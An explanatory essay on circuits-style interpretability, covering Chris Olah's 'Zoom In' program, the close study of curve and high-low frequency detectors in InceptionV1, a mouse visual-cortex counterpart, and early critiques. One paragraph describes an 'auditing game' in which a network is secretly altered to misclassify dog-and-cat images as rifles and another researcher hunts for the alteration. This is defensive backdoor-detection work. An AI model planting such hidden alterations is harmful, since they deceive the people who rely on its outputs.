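# Naturalist research taste in circuits-style interpretability

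## What the naturalist stance is and where it came from

Circuits-style interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain neural networks by studying their individual parts. Engineers choose a network's general layout and a goal, such as naming the object in a photograph. An automatic training procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does the task well, so no person decides how the network does it. Chris Olah, the researcher most closely associated with circuits-style interpretability, compared this with ordinary software in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Programmers turn a design into source code, then compile it into a binary that a machine can run. Training produces the binary directly from the goal, and Olah wants to recover something like the missing source code.

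The people who began this work, most of them at OpenAI between 2018 and 2020, also share a view of how to do it well. They spend a long time on single parts of a network. They compare the network to an organism and their tools to a microscope. They trust striking observations that nobody has yet turned into measurements, and they put understanding ahead of scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that machine learning researchers use to rank their systems. "Naturalist stance" is a descriptive label for these four habits. The researchers don't use it themselves, but speak of "natural science" and "qualitative research".

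The wider field is called mechanistic interpretability, a name that Wiegreffe (2024) traces to the articles Olah's team began publishing in March 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe four ways people now use it. Some use it only for claims about causes inside a network, and others for any study of a network's insides, for all interpretability research, or for a particular community with its own culture. The naturalist stance is part of both that community's culture and its method, which is one reason to look at who holds it as well as what they found.

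### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron in a network takes in several numbers and puts out one, its activation. Each input has a weight, a number that sets how much the input counts and whether it pushes the output up or down. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. In many networks that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

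Suppose a neuron receives the activations of three earlier neurons, which respond to wheels, car windows and fur. Its weights are 1.5, 1 and −2, and its bias is −1. On a photograph of a car the three inputs are 2, 1 and 0:

(1.5 × 2) + (1 × 1) + (−2 × 0) − 1 = 3, and ReLU leaves 3.

On a photograph of a dog at a car window the inputs are 0, 1 and 2:

(1.5 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (−2 × 2) − 1 = −4, and ReLU gives 0.

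The neuron fires for the car but not for the dog. A reader can interpret its weights of 1.5, 1 and −2 as a rough description of a car, with wheels and windows but no fur, only if they know what the inputs stand for.

The neurons in a real network form layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before it. An image network also applies the same neuron at every position in the picture, so the link between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a car detector in InceptionV1, the image classifier from which they took most of their early examples. Its weights make it respond more strongly to windows at the top of the grid and wheels at the bottom.

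A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature. A feature can also correspond to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. For example, if two neurons have activations 3 and 1, the activation along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, which may track a property that neither neuron tracks alone. The direction (1, 0) corresponds to the first neuron by itself. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them, which researchers study as a small algorithm. If two features are directions n₁ and n₂ in neighboring layers, the weight between them is n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where W is the matrix of all weights from one layer to the next.

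These definitions are tentative. In the 2023 talk, Olah admitted that he had no compelling definition of a feature. He did not want to define it as something people can understand, since a network may have concepts that people lack. He believes in his heart that a feature is a fundamental unit of the network's computation, but he could not make that precise. He thinks it is productive to start with a vague idea and sharpen it along the way, as mathematicians often do. That is reasonable, but claims about features are hard to refute while nobody can say exactly what counts as one.

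Researchers mainly use two tools to find out what a neuron responds to. Feature visualization starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels so that the neuron fires more strongly. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so the image is evidence of what causes the neuron to fire. Olah still treats the image as only a suggestion of what the neuron does, like a variable name in a program whose actual code is the weights. Dataset examples are real inputs that make the neuron fire, usually the ones that do so most strongly. They show what activates the neuron in practice and can reveal a second trigger that the visualization missed.

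Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they appear to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in InceptionV1, fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are a serious problem for anyone trying to interpret a network's weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them combines 25 possible connections that nobody can consider separately.

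Olah and colleagues proposed an explanation they called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. They had noticed that InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer but none in the next, where the car signal is spread over a number of neurons that mainly respond to dogs. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still separate the two, and the network saves a neuron. This is possible because an n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. Olah reported in his talk that, in later experiments on tiny networks, a network given features that were always active stored only as many as it had dimensions, while one given rare features stored five in two dimensions.

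### From Google Brain to Goodfire

*Who is Chris Olah?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Olah dropped out of university after about a year and joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, as an intern in 2015. There he helped launch DeepDream, a program that alters photographs to exaggerate whatever a network's neurons respond to, and developed feature visualization. He also co-founded *Distill*, an online journal. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) gives the fullest account of his motives from that period. Hubinger wrote it after long exchanges with Olah but warned that it was his own interpretation. In Hubinger's account, machine learning researchers earned academic credit, and with it jobs and tenure, mainly for papers that set benchmark records. *Distill* was set up like a conventional journal so that researchers could also get citations for careful explanations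 and interactive diagrams.

From 2018 to 2020 Olah led OpenAI's interpretability group, the Clarity team. *Zoom In* credits Olah with starting to trace neurons back to their weights in 2018, and Gabriel Goh with extending the method and finding the first pattern that recurs across circuits. Nick Cammarata applied the method to much larger circuits, characterized the curve detectors in detail and brought in ideas from systems biology, while Ludwig Schubert analyzed another family of neurons. In 2019 the neuroscientist Brian Wandell criticized the team for not using tuning curves, which are standard plots in vision science of how a neuron's response changes as the stimulus varies. The team credits him with making the work stronger.

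Olah and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021. Amodei, its chief executive, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company made interpretability central to its plans and turned from image models to language models. The first paper in the new series, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), came out that December. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. Amodei remembers that a few neurons in these models were immediately interpretable but the vast majority were an incoherent mixture of words and concepts, so superposition was the team's main obstacle for some time.

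The approach spread further through people. Neel Nanda, who had worked with Olah at Anthropic, told AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, that by early 2023 he was doing independent research and producing material to help build the field. He now leads interpretability at Google DeepMind. Cammarata is at Goodfire, a company devoted to interpretability, as is Tom McGrath, who had advised the Clarity team on *Zoom In* while a researcher at DeepMind. Goodfire aims to use interpretability findings to steer how models are trained. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reported that Cammarata and Nanda were arguing in public over how readable neurons are.

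### The argument of "Zoom In"

The Clarity team published its program in *Distill* on 10 March 2020. Olah and colleagues begin with history. Several sciences, they write, changed when a new instrument let people see in finer detail, as microscopes did with cells and X-ray crystallography with DNA. The change was one of kind, since cell biology is a different inquiry from zoology and not just a more careful version of it. Most interpretability research at the time looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behavior. The team asked what would happen if people spent thousands of hours on individual neurons and weights instead, and answered with three claims that they called speculative:

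1. Features are the basic units of a neural network. They correspond to directions, and people can study them rigorously and come to understand them.
2. Weights join features into circuits, and people can study and understand these too.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks, including networks that learn different tasks. The team's word for this is universality.

This list is modeled on one that Theodor Schwann drew up for cells in 1839. Schwann held that the cell is the unit of structure in living things, and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of the organism. Biologists still accept both ideas. He also held that cells form freely, much as crystals do, which was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues chose the parallel because of this mistake. They think it is worth stating a strong version of what one believes even if part of it turns out to be just as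 wrong.

The team's evidence is uneven. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about features. Many took meaningful neurons for granted, while others suspected that image networks mostly register texture, and that a supposed object detector may only detect a texture that often accompanies the object. The team's main example is a family of curve detectors, which they examined in seven different ways. High-low frequency detectors are stronger evidence in one respect. These neurons fire when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other is smooth, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The team did not expect them and at first did not understand them, so it is hard to argue that the team only found what it was looking for. The general claim that a typical neuron is understandable has weaker support, since it rests on the team's long experience and not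 on a count.

The best example of a circuit, beyond curves, detects dog heads across four layers. The network builds separate pathways for heads facing left and right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to either direction. A simpler solution would have been to detect a jumble of eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. The researchers had expected a mess and were surprised that training produced something so orderly.

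Universality has the least support, and "Zoom In" calls its evidence for it anecdotal. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors appear in several image networks with different designs, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and also in networks trained to recognize places instead of objects. But these are simple features from early layers. Earlier studies had shown that neurons in different networks can correlate strongly, but this doesn't establish that they detect the same feature, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would also correlate. If universality were false, circuits research could continue, but researchers could not hope for a "periodic table" of visual features that holds across models, and would have to study a handful of important networks one at a time.

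The authors defend the style of their work with two further comparisons. One is to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's distinction between "normal science", in which a community shares a paradigm, and "extraordinary science", in which it has none. McGrath had pointed out to the team that extraordinary science describes interpretability well, because people in the field do not agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. The comparison explains why the field has no accepted standard, but it does not count in the work's favor. The authors acknowledge that researchers in such a period struggle to be productive. A mistaken school can also last a long time in a field without common tests.

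The other comparison is with Robert Hooke. Olah and colleagues write that microscopes languished for around fifty years until Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings of what he had seen through one, including the first picture of a cell. They sensed that their peers worried interpretability was too qualitative to be scientific, and they reply that the discovery of cells was qualitative too. This is a good answer to the claim that science must be quantitative. But people remember Hooke's cells and have mostly forgotten what other observers wrongly believed they saw, so the example doesn't show that a given observation about a network is sound.

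### Three standards, and what it takes to be wrong

*Zoom In* describes three standards that interpretability, which lacks its own, could borrow from other fields. Researchers with a background in deep learning often want a benchmark that scores how effective an interpretability method is. Those from human-computer interaction may prefer user studies, which test methods on the people meant to use them. Olah and colleagues favor the standard of natural science, under which researchers would study a network as a biologist studies an organism and make empirical claims that evidence could prove false. They want to know whether a method's findings are true, while benchmarks and user studies measure whether the method is useful.

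They think few people worked this way because it is very hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network. Circuits are small enough to avoid this problem. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change, and for a very small circuit the prediction follows mathematically. In the invented car detector above, setting the weight from the wheel neuron to zero should reduce the output for the car photograph from 3 to 0, because (1 × 1) − 1 = 0.

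The example also shows a limit of the test. That sum is the same whatever the inputs are called, so it confirms the wiring but not that the "wheel" input detects wheels. Testing the interpretation requires a prediction about pictures, such as that the neuron will no longer distinguish a car from a shop window once the wheel weight is removed. If it still does, part of the explanation about wheels and windows is wrong. Claims about circuits are therefore falsifiable, but how much a successful edit proves depends on whether the researcher predicted only the sum or also how the neuron responds to pictures.

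Scope is the other difficulty. The authors concede that statements about circuits cover far less than statements about a model's behavior, but they hope that enough effort will break the large statements down into small ones, so that circuits can serve as an "epistemic foundation". In a 2021 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, when the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He was still optimistic, partly because recognizing recurring patterns can make a network many times simpler to describe. *Trading places*, a commentary in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, gives some reason for doubt. It points to theoretical results that a full understanding of circuits would require, in the worst case, a number of interventions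 that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Whether trained networks are easier to understand than the worst case is an empirical question.

The Clarity team also used methods other than natural science. Hubinger describes an "auditing game" that the team was already using in 2019 to measure its progress. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it classifies images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another has to identify the alteration using interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. The game tests usefulness and has a right answer, so it is much closer to a benchmark than to Hooke's drawings.

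### Research taste and the four habits

In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah (2021) roughly defines research taste as the ability to choose good problems to work on. He thinks it is hard to acquire because it usually takes months to find out whether an idea was any good, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. He therefore devised exercises to speed up learning, and he warned that people pick up much of their taste from those around them. The four habits of the naturalist stance are a taste in this sense because researchers use them to decide which neuron is worth half a year of study before anyone can know what the work will yield.

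Close reading, the most distinctive of these practices, is the long, detailed study of one neuron, feature or circuit, using many kinds of evidence. Olah said in his 2023 talk that he had spent so long studying InceptionV1 that he knew what one of its units did from the serial number alone.

Olah's biological comparisons go beyond the microscope. He likes to say that AI systems are grown more than built, and in the 2021 interview he said that if an alien organism able to do what neural networks do landed on Earth, biologists would fight for the right to study it. Hubinger reports that Olah hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, whose experience with pathways and recurring patterns might be as useful as training in machine learning. Olah believes they would find the work easier than their old jobs. Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network without harming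 any, know the strength of every connection, and can give a colleague an exact copy of the network.

Olah and his Anthropic colleague Adam Jermyn made the fullest case for qualitative results in a 2024 note, *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They start with Anscombe's quartet, a set of four small datasets that share the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look entirely different when plotted. They argue that any single number hides most of what is going on. A mature science can still rely on single numbers because it has narrowed the possibilities. A physicist deciding between two theories of gravity, for example, can look for one quantity on which they differ. A physicist of the 1800s who wondered why the Sun shines could not have done this, because nuclear physics was not yet among the options. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is at this earlier stage, where careful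 measurement of the wrong quantity only looks rigorous. They do not reject numbers, and they concede that it is "exceedingly easy" to fool oneself with qualitative work.

In Hubinger's account, Olah hoped that machine learning as a whole would put understanding ahead of benchmark scores. He wanted a field in which people improve models because they know why the models work, and in which many researchers build nothing and simply catalog the circuits they find. He had safety reasons for this, above all the chance to catch a dangerous flaw in a system before anyone deploys it. In the 2023 talk, he repeated a longtime colleague's matter-of-fact remark that all interpretability research is "bullshit", and invited the skeptics in his audience to come and argue. Near the end, he said that what moves him most is a belief, "only perhaps semi-rational", that neural networks are full of beautiful structure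 for anyone willing to make the effort to find it. He added that some of what looks messy turns out to be something beautiful that nobody had understood yet. The high-low frequency detectors support this. But a researcher who expects beautiful structure can treat any mess as a discovery still to come, so no amount of mess will count against the expectation.

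## Curve detectors in an image model: a close reading with many tests

Ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, respond to curved lines and edges. Nobody designed them to do this; they formed as InceptionV1 learned to sort photographs into categories such as dog breeds. OpenAI's Clarity team spent months studying them, partly because curves are an intermediate case in a dispute over which features image networks detect. Most researchers accept that these networks contain edge detectors, but many doubt that they contain detectors for ears or faces. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) hoped to persuade skeptics that at least this feature exists, or else to find out exactly where they disagreed.

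Each neuron responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation. One fires for an arch, another for a cup shape, and others for the positions in between. The authors separate four claims that people may have in mind when they say that such a neuron detects curves:

- Causality: the curve itself makes the neuron fire, and not something that tends to accompany curves.
- Generality: the neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colors and textures.
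- Purity: the neuron has no unrelated second function.
- Family: the ten neurons together cover all orientations.

Evidence for one of these may not support another, so the team collected several kinds. Olah and colleagues list seven arguments in *Zoom In*, none specific to curves. Four are about what the neurons respond to, and three are about their wiring.

### What makes the neurons fire

Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded it for making images that differed from one another. If the neuron had responded about equally to curves and to fur, some of the images should have shown fur. This is good evidence that curves cause the neuron's strongest responses. But the neuron could respond to something else at the modest levels where it usually fires, and the optimized images would look the same.

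Dataset examples cover the rest of the activation range. The photographs that excite each neuron most show curves in the expected orientation, while those that excite it moderately tend to show flatter or tilted ones. If the strongest examples had been a mix of unrelated subjects, the interpretation would have failed. But many of the strongest examples for 3b:379, the neuron Cammarata and colleagues studied most, are clocks, so judging from the photographs alone, it might have been a clock detector.

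They checked this with attribution, which calculates how much each earlier neuron contributed to the result by multiplying the neuron's activation by its weight. They then generated pictures of what the main contributors respond to, and these pictures showed curves.

In the most demanding test on photographs, Cammarata labeled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly 3b:379 had fired for them. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and "opposing" curves, which were more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation. The labels separated cleanly by activation. Curves excited the neuron most, imperfect curves excited it weakly, and opposing curves pushed it furthest below its firing threshold. The test could easily have failed by showing no relation between label and activation, but the labels all came from one person who knew the hypothesis.

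In the same data, 3b:379 fires in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Awkwardly, once the team accounted for how rare strong activations are, the neuron fired weakly or not at all for most of the images that count as curves. The team attributed this at least partly to labeling errors and the rarity of clear curves. For the same reason, they did not publish a precision-recall curve, which plots the share of a detector's detections that are correct against the share of real cases it catches.

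They used a different measure, which weights each activation by its size. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 1 for 90 of 1,000 images and at strength 10 for another 10. The weak responses add up to 90 and the strong ones to 100, so the ten strong responses supply over half of the neuron's total output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379.

The remaining 45% comes from images that Cammarata put in neither group. *Curve Detectors* suggests that these are labeling errors or cases where a noisy image makes the neuron misfire. Attribution revealed faint curves in many of them, and Cammarata had found faint curves hard to judge because he began to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of pictures. The paper concludes that in such cases the neuron is a "superhuman curve detector". But most of the inputs to 3b:379 are curve and line detectors,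 so attribution for a false alarm may well show a faint curve too. The 55% figure fits both a noisy curve detector and a curve detector with a minor second role. Evidence from the wiring is more useful for telling these apart.

The team also tested synthetic images, which contained no clocks. They drew plain curves, varied their radius and orientation, and measured the neuron's response. The best drawings raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Filling in the shape or changing its color made little difference, which supports the view that the neuron detects curves in general. The researchers also drew angles made of two straight lines to test whether the neuron would respond to any shape with the right slant. It responded when either line ran along the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve.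 The peak response rose as they rounded the corner.

Two results from the drawings complicate the label "curve detector". The detectors respond partially to straight edges at the right orientation, which the authors treat as curves of infinite radius. That extension is reasonable, but it loosens the definition. Barely visible changes to a drawing also sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. The authors call the detectors "fragile and non-robust", and they found the same weakness in other families of neurons as early as the second layer.

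The fourth argument, joint tuning, concerns the ten neurons as a group. The researchers took photographs that excite one curve detector and rotated them. As the photographs turned, that detector's response fell smoothly and the detector for the next orientation began to fire. Ten neurons that responded to unrelated features would not have fired in sequence like this. The test draws partly on advice from the neuroscientist Brian Wandell, who had pressed the team to use tuning curves and stressed the importance of families of neurons.

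In the detailed article, Cammarata and colleagues measured two large gaps and some smaller ones in the curve detectors' coverage, which *Zoom In* describes as spanning the full 360 degrees. Other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations help fill these gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) reexamined these early layers with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few features. At least some neurons that had made no sense on their own turned out to help represent interpretable features. A catalog of interpretable neurons can therefore miss part of what a layer represents, even in the layers the Clarity team knew best.

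### Reading the algorithm off the weights

The remaining arguments depend on the weights. Mixed3b takes its input from a layer called mixed3a, which already contains simpler "early" curve detectors. These are less selective, and they respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each early detector to each full one. Olah and colleagues found that one can read these grids almost like diagrams:

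1. When the early and full detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. At each point along the curve, a small piece of curve that runs in the right direction excites the full detector.
2. When the two have opposing orientations, the weights along the curve are negative, so pieces that bend the wrong way inhibit the full detector.
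3. When the orientations are close but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the two agree better.
4. For a full detector with a different orientation, the whole pattern rotates to match.

A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose a full detector takes input from three points along an arch. At each point it has a weight of 1 from an early arch detector and −1 from an early cup detector, and its bias is −3. On an arch, the arch detectors fire at strength 2 at all three points, which gives 6 − 3 = 3. On a cup, the cup detectors fire at 2 and the arch detectors respond weakly at 0.5, which gives 1.5 − 6 − 3 = −7.5, and ReLU turns this into 0. A scrap of arch at a single point gives 2 − 3 = −1, which also becomes 0. The detector fires only when several pieces line up, and the inhibition cancels the early detectors' weak response to curves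 facing the wrong way. The real neurons in mixed3b also lack that weak response.

The rotation in step 4 is the most striking part. InceptionV1's design forces a neuron to use the same weights at every position in a picture, but it doesn't force neurons for different orientations to use rotated copies of the same weights, so that pattern came from training. Olah and Jermyn later called this kind of pattern a "signal of structure", meaning one too complex to be noise or a measurement artifact.

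If the neuron had really detected fur or clocks, the team should have found strong weights from texture neurons, or no pattern at all. They saw nothing to suggest a second cause of firing, though they add that there are "many smaller weights we don't understand the role of". This gap matters because many small weights can add up to a large effect. The team accepts that a curve detector may also fire for some other kind of stimulus, but argues that any such stimulus must be rare or excite the neuron only weakly.

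The weights also show which later neurons use the curve detectors. Most of these neurons detect things that plausibly involve curves, such as circles, spirals and curved surfaces in three dimensions, and they use the curve detectors in the expected way. Heavy use by neurons that have nothing to do with curves would have cast doubt on the label "curve detector". But this argument depends on the later neurons being labeled correctly. One neuron in the next layer, 4a:406, looked like a detector for upward-facing curves with a puzzling response at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Cammarata and colleagues use it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be, since calling it a curve detector or a tilted-circle detector is a matter of judgment.

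### The handwritten circuit

In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah asked on a slide how the team knew it wasn't fooling itself. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, such as InceptionV1.) He gave two answers. First, the team could edit a circuit and get the change it expected. When it removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified right-facing animals. Second, the team had rebuilt the curve detectors by hand.

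*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) used a small Python program to fill in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. It then compared the resulting "artificial artificial neural network" with the original on synthetic curves. The handwritten neurons responded much as the learned ones do over a range of radii and orientations.

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who reviewed the articles in his *Alignment Newsletter*, stresses that one author set the weights without looking at those of the original network. This matters because copying the weights would not require understanding why they work. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a person can understand it because its structure repeats. Simple stripe detectors called Gabor filters feed into rough line detectors, which feed into better line detectors and early curve detectors, and these feed into the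 full curve detectors. At each stage, the neurons are mostly rotated copies of one another. Shah reports that this symmetry cuts the amount one has to understand by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of roughly 1,000 parameters.

This was the hardest of the seven tests to pass by accident. If the explanation had left out something essential, the handwritten neurons would not have responded selectively to curves. But the test shows only that the mechanism is sufficient for detecting curves in simple images. Shah notes that the handwritten version does not handle varied colors and textures as the original does. Handling that variety is most of what the authors mean by generality, so their account explains how the neurons detect a curve in a simple image better than how they detect one in a cluttered photograph. Some of the small weights that nobody could explain may well help the original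 neurons handle varied colors and textures. The match on drawn curves also doesn't show how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs if the handwritten neurons replaced its own.

Shah still considers the result a powerful validation. He writes that he was often convinced by the first three kinds of evidence, and then found three more. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, calls reverse engineering the weights the gold standard of evidence, though he thinks it takes a lot of labor and is probably much harder to scale than methods that intervene on a network's activations. He also points out that the curve circuit is not "end-to-end", because it explains how pixels lead to a neuron that represents a curve, but not how the network gets from there to its answer.

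### A feature nobody predicted

Curves are also an easy target because anyone might guess that a vision system would detect them, and biologists had already found curve detectors in animals. High-low frequency detectors, which fire where fine detail meets a smooth area, surprised even the team. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports a family of fifteen in mixed3a and applies most of the same tests to them.

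The photographs that excite these neurons include a microphone's metal lattice and a hummingbird's head feathers against blurred backgrounds, and a music player's brushed metal next to its shiny screen. The neurons sometimes fire where detail changes within a single object, so they detect more than boundaries between objects. The researchers also used synthetic patterns to vary the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered the full circle.

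The detectors' responses could not show how the network builds them, so the team examined the wiring. A network could build such a detector from smaller ones that already have an orientation, or by placing two components without any orientation side by side. The team analyzed the weights with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few simple patterns. The weights separated into two groups of earlier neurons, the same two for every detector. When the team tested the groups on synthetic textures, one responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, mostly regardless of orientation. Each detector's orientation comes entirely from how its inputs from these groups are arranged. The fine group excites the detector on one side and the coarse group excites it on the other, while each group inhibits it on the opposite side.

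InceptionV1 connects these layers through a narrow intermediate step, which could by itself produce a few clear factors, so the researchers repeated the analysis on networks without that step. They found similar factors. Some details still did not fit. For instance, one of the earlier neurons already detects contrasts in texture and has its own spatial layout, but it seems to contribute only as a detector of fine detail.

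In the next layer, the researchers looked at the 20 neurons with the strongest connections to the high-low frequency detectors. Eight of them help detect boundaries. These neurons respond in mostly the same way whichever side is more detailed, which makes sense if the network uses a change in detail as a sign that one object ends and another begins.

These detectors also provide the best early evidence for universality across networks. Olah and colleagues had only anecdotes in 2020, but they said a proper test would require characterizing a feature carefully, finding it in many networks, and showing that the same weights build it in each. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* partly meets this standard. The team found such neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In three networks other than InceptionV1, they also found that the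 detectors combine a fine and a coarse component in the same way. In a version of AlexNet trained on pictures of places, they found only "candidate" detectors. Because this evidence covers one simple feature near the input, we can infer little from it about whether networks share their more abstract features.

### A counterpart in the mouse brain

*Zoom In* also proposed a bolder test of universality. If artificial networks could predict a feature unknown to biologists, and biologists then found it in animals, that would be "extremely strong evidence." Some neuroscientists had suggested to the team that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

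Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported something similar in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see. Overnight, they trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's responses, then used this "digital twin" to generate 20 images per neuron that should all excite it strongly but look as different from one another as possible. The method is close to feature visualization with a reward for diversity, except that the researchers could check the result in a living brain by showing the images to the same mice the next day.

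The images worked, producing on average 75% of the response to each neuron's single best image, though the prediction was 85%. For many neurons, the images had two parts. The neuron needed a fixed pattern in one part, but almost any crop from a particular texture would do in the other. To test this description, the researchers built new images from it. Images with one fixed part and one textured part drew 86% of the response to the original set, while images made entirely of texture drew only 31%.

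The link to high-low frequency detectors is that in about three quarters of the neurons, the textured part favored finer detail than the fixed part. The team also took outlines of birds from photographs, filled object and background with different striped patterns, and looked for the picture that excited each neuron most. That picture contained a boundary for 99% of neurons. The two sides differed only in the fineness of the stripes for 39% of neurons, only in their orientation for 22%, and in both for 38%. Andreas Tolias, a co-author, said in a University of Göttingen press release that such signals are "precisely" what is needed to separate an object from its background.

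Ding and colleagues write that this property "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors, and they cite the Distill work. So neuroscientists did find a counterpart, which supports the prediction in *Zoom In*, but the evidence is not as strong as the Clarity team had hoped for. The researchers tested the two-part structure in living mice, but they ran the bird-outline experiment only on the digital twin, which is itself a convolutional network. The mouse neurons also differ from the artificial ones, since many respond to changes in orientation as well as in fineness. The two groups had also been in contact, since *Zoom In* thanks Sophia Sanborn, an author of the mouse study, for discussing its links with neuroscience.

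The neuroscientists became more cautious. The abstract of a preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), proposed that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". In the published article, they suggest only that this kind of neuron may be a boundary-detecting feature that both systems share. The weaker claim is easier to defend because objects in focus against blurred backgrounds are common in what animals see and in what people photograph, so two very different learning systems could learn the same feature without having much else in common.

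### What the standard costs

The evidence that curve detectors detect curves is very good, and Olah and colleagues are probably right that it meets the standards of neuroscience. Much of it was available only because curves are simple. Anyone can draw thousands of them with known radii and orientations. The detectors are only a few layers from the pixels, so the team could trace every connection back to the image. The ten neurons respond to curves at different rotations, so the team could treat them as variations on one neuron. A dog-head neuron has none of these advantages. The team suggests making synthetic examples for it by viewing a 3D model from different angles, and they concede that several of their methods become laborious for such features. They expect the arguments from wiring to remain easy, but those arguments depend on correct labels for all the neurons that feed into the one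 under study, and errors in the labels can build up from layer to layer.

The other drawback is the time this takes. Cammarata and colleagues first expected to understand the curve family in a week. They spent months, and concluded that a complete account would fill a book. Olah said in his 2020 talk that InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons. Even at three months for every ten neurons, one person would need 250 years to study them all this closely.

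The team didn't do this. Olah said that they understood about 3,000 neurons "quite well", including roughly 80% of those in the early layers, but most of that understanding rests on much less work. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, the team's catalog of early neurons, acknowledges that many entries had only a few minutes of cursory investigation. The seven arguments show how thoroughly the team could test a label, but they don't establish that the other labels are reliable.

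Cammarata and colleagues answer that they understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and that months of testing added detail without overturning that first impression. If this is typical, a feature visualization and a page of dataset examples are usually enough, and the slower tests can serve as spot checks. But one successful check on an unusually easy family of neurons is weak evidence that it is typical. A better test would apply the full set of methods to neurons chosen at random, including obscure ones from later layers, and count how often the first impression was wrong.

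Even a good result from that test might not carry over to the models people now care about most. Nanda thinks the idea that each neuron represents one feature is mostly true of InceptionV1 but "at best only slightly true" of transformers. The team could begin with ten clean neurons and ask what they did, but researchers working on a language model usually have to find a feature before they can study it.

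## Do striking neurons matter? Ablation experiments and tests with human subjects

None of the seven arguments for curve detectors measures how much InceptionV1's accuracy depends on them. A neuron may respond to exactly what researchers claim and still have little effect on the network's answers. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, the first full critique of the naturalist stance, rests partly on this gap. Leavitt and Morcos, both at Facebook AI Research, published it in October 2020, seven months after *Zoom In*. It lists Olah's papers from 2017, 2018 and 2020 among those that make claims "based solely on visualization or qualitative properties".

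The critics' main charge is that interpretability researchers seldom state hypotheses that could turn out false in an informative way. For example, finding one face neuron is enough to confirm that a network contains one, but it doesn't show what the neuron does for the network. The critics also explain why such weak claims survive. A vivid picture makes people feel they understand, whether or not it is accurate. Researchers rarely check that a method reflects something the network depends on. They inspect images when they could measure, so they may unknowingly pick favorable examples or see what they already believe. Many also promise to help humans understand networks but never test this in a controlled experiment with humans.

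Critics cite saliency maps as a warning. These heatmaps are meant to show which parts of a picture influenced a network's decision, and people had applied them even to medical images. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, and many of the methods still produced nearly identical maps. An edge detector, which involves no network, often gave similar results. The maps had looked right because they highlighted edges, which people also find important.

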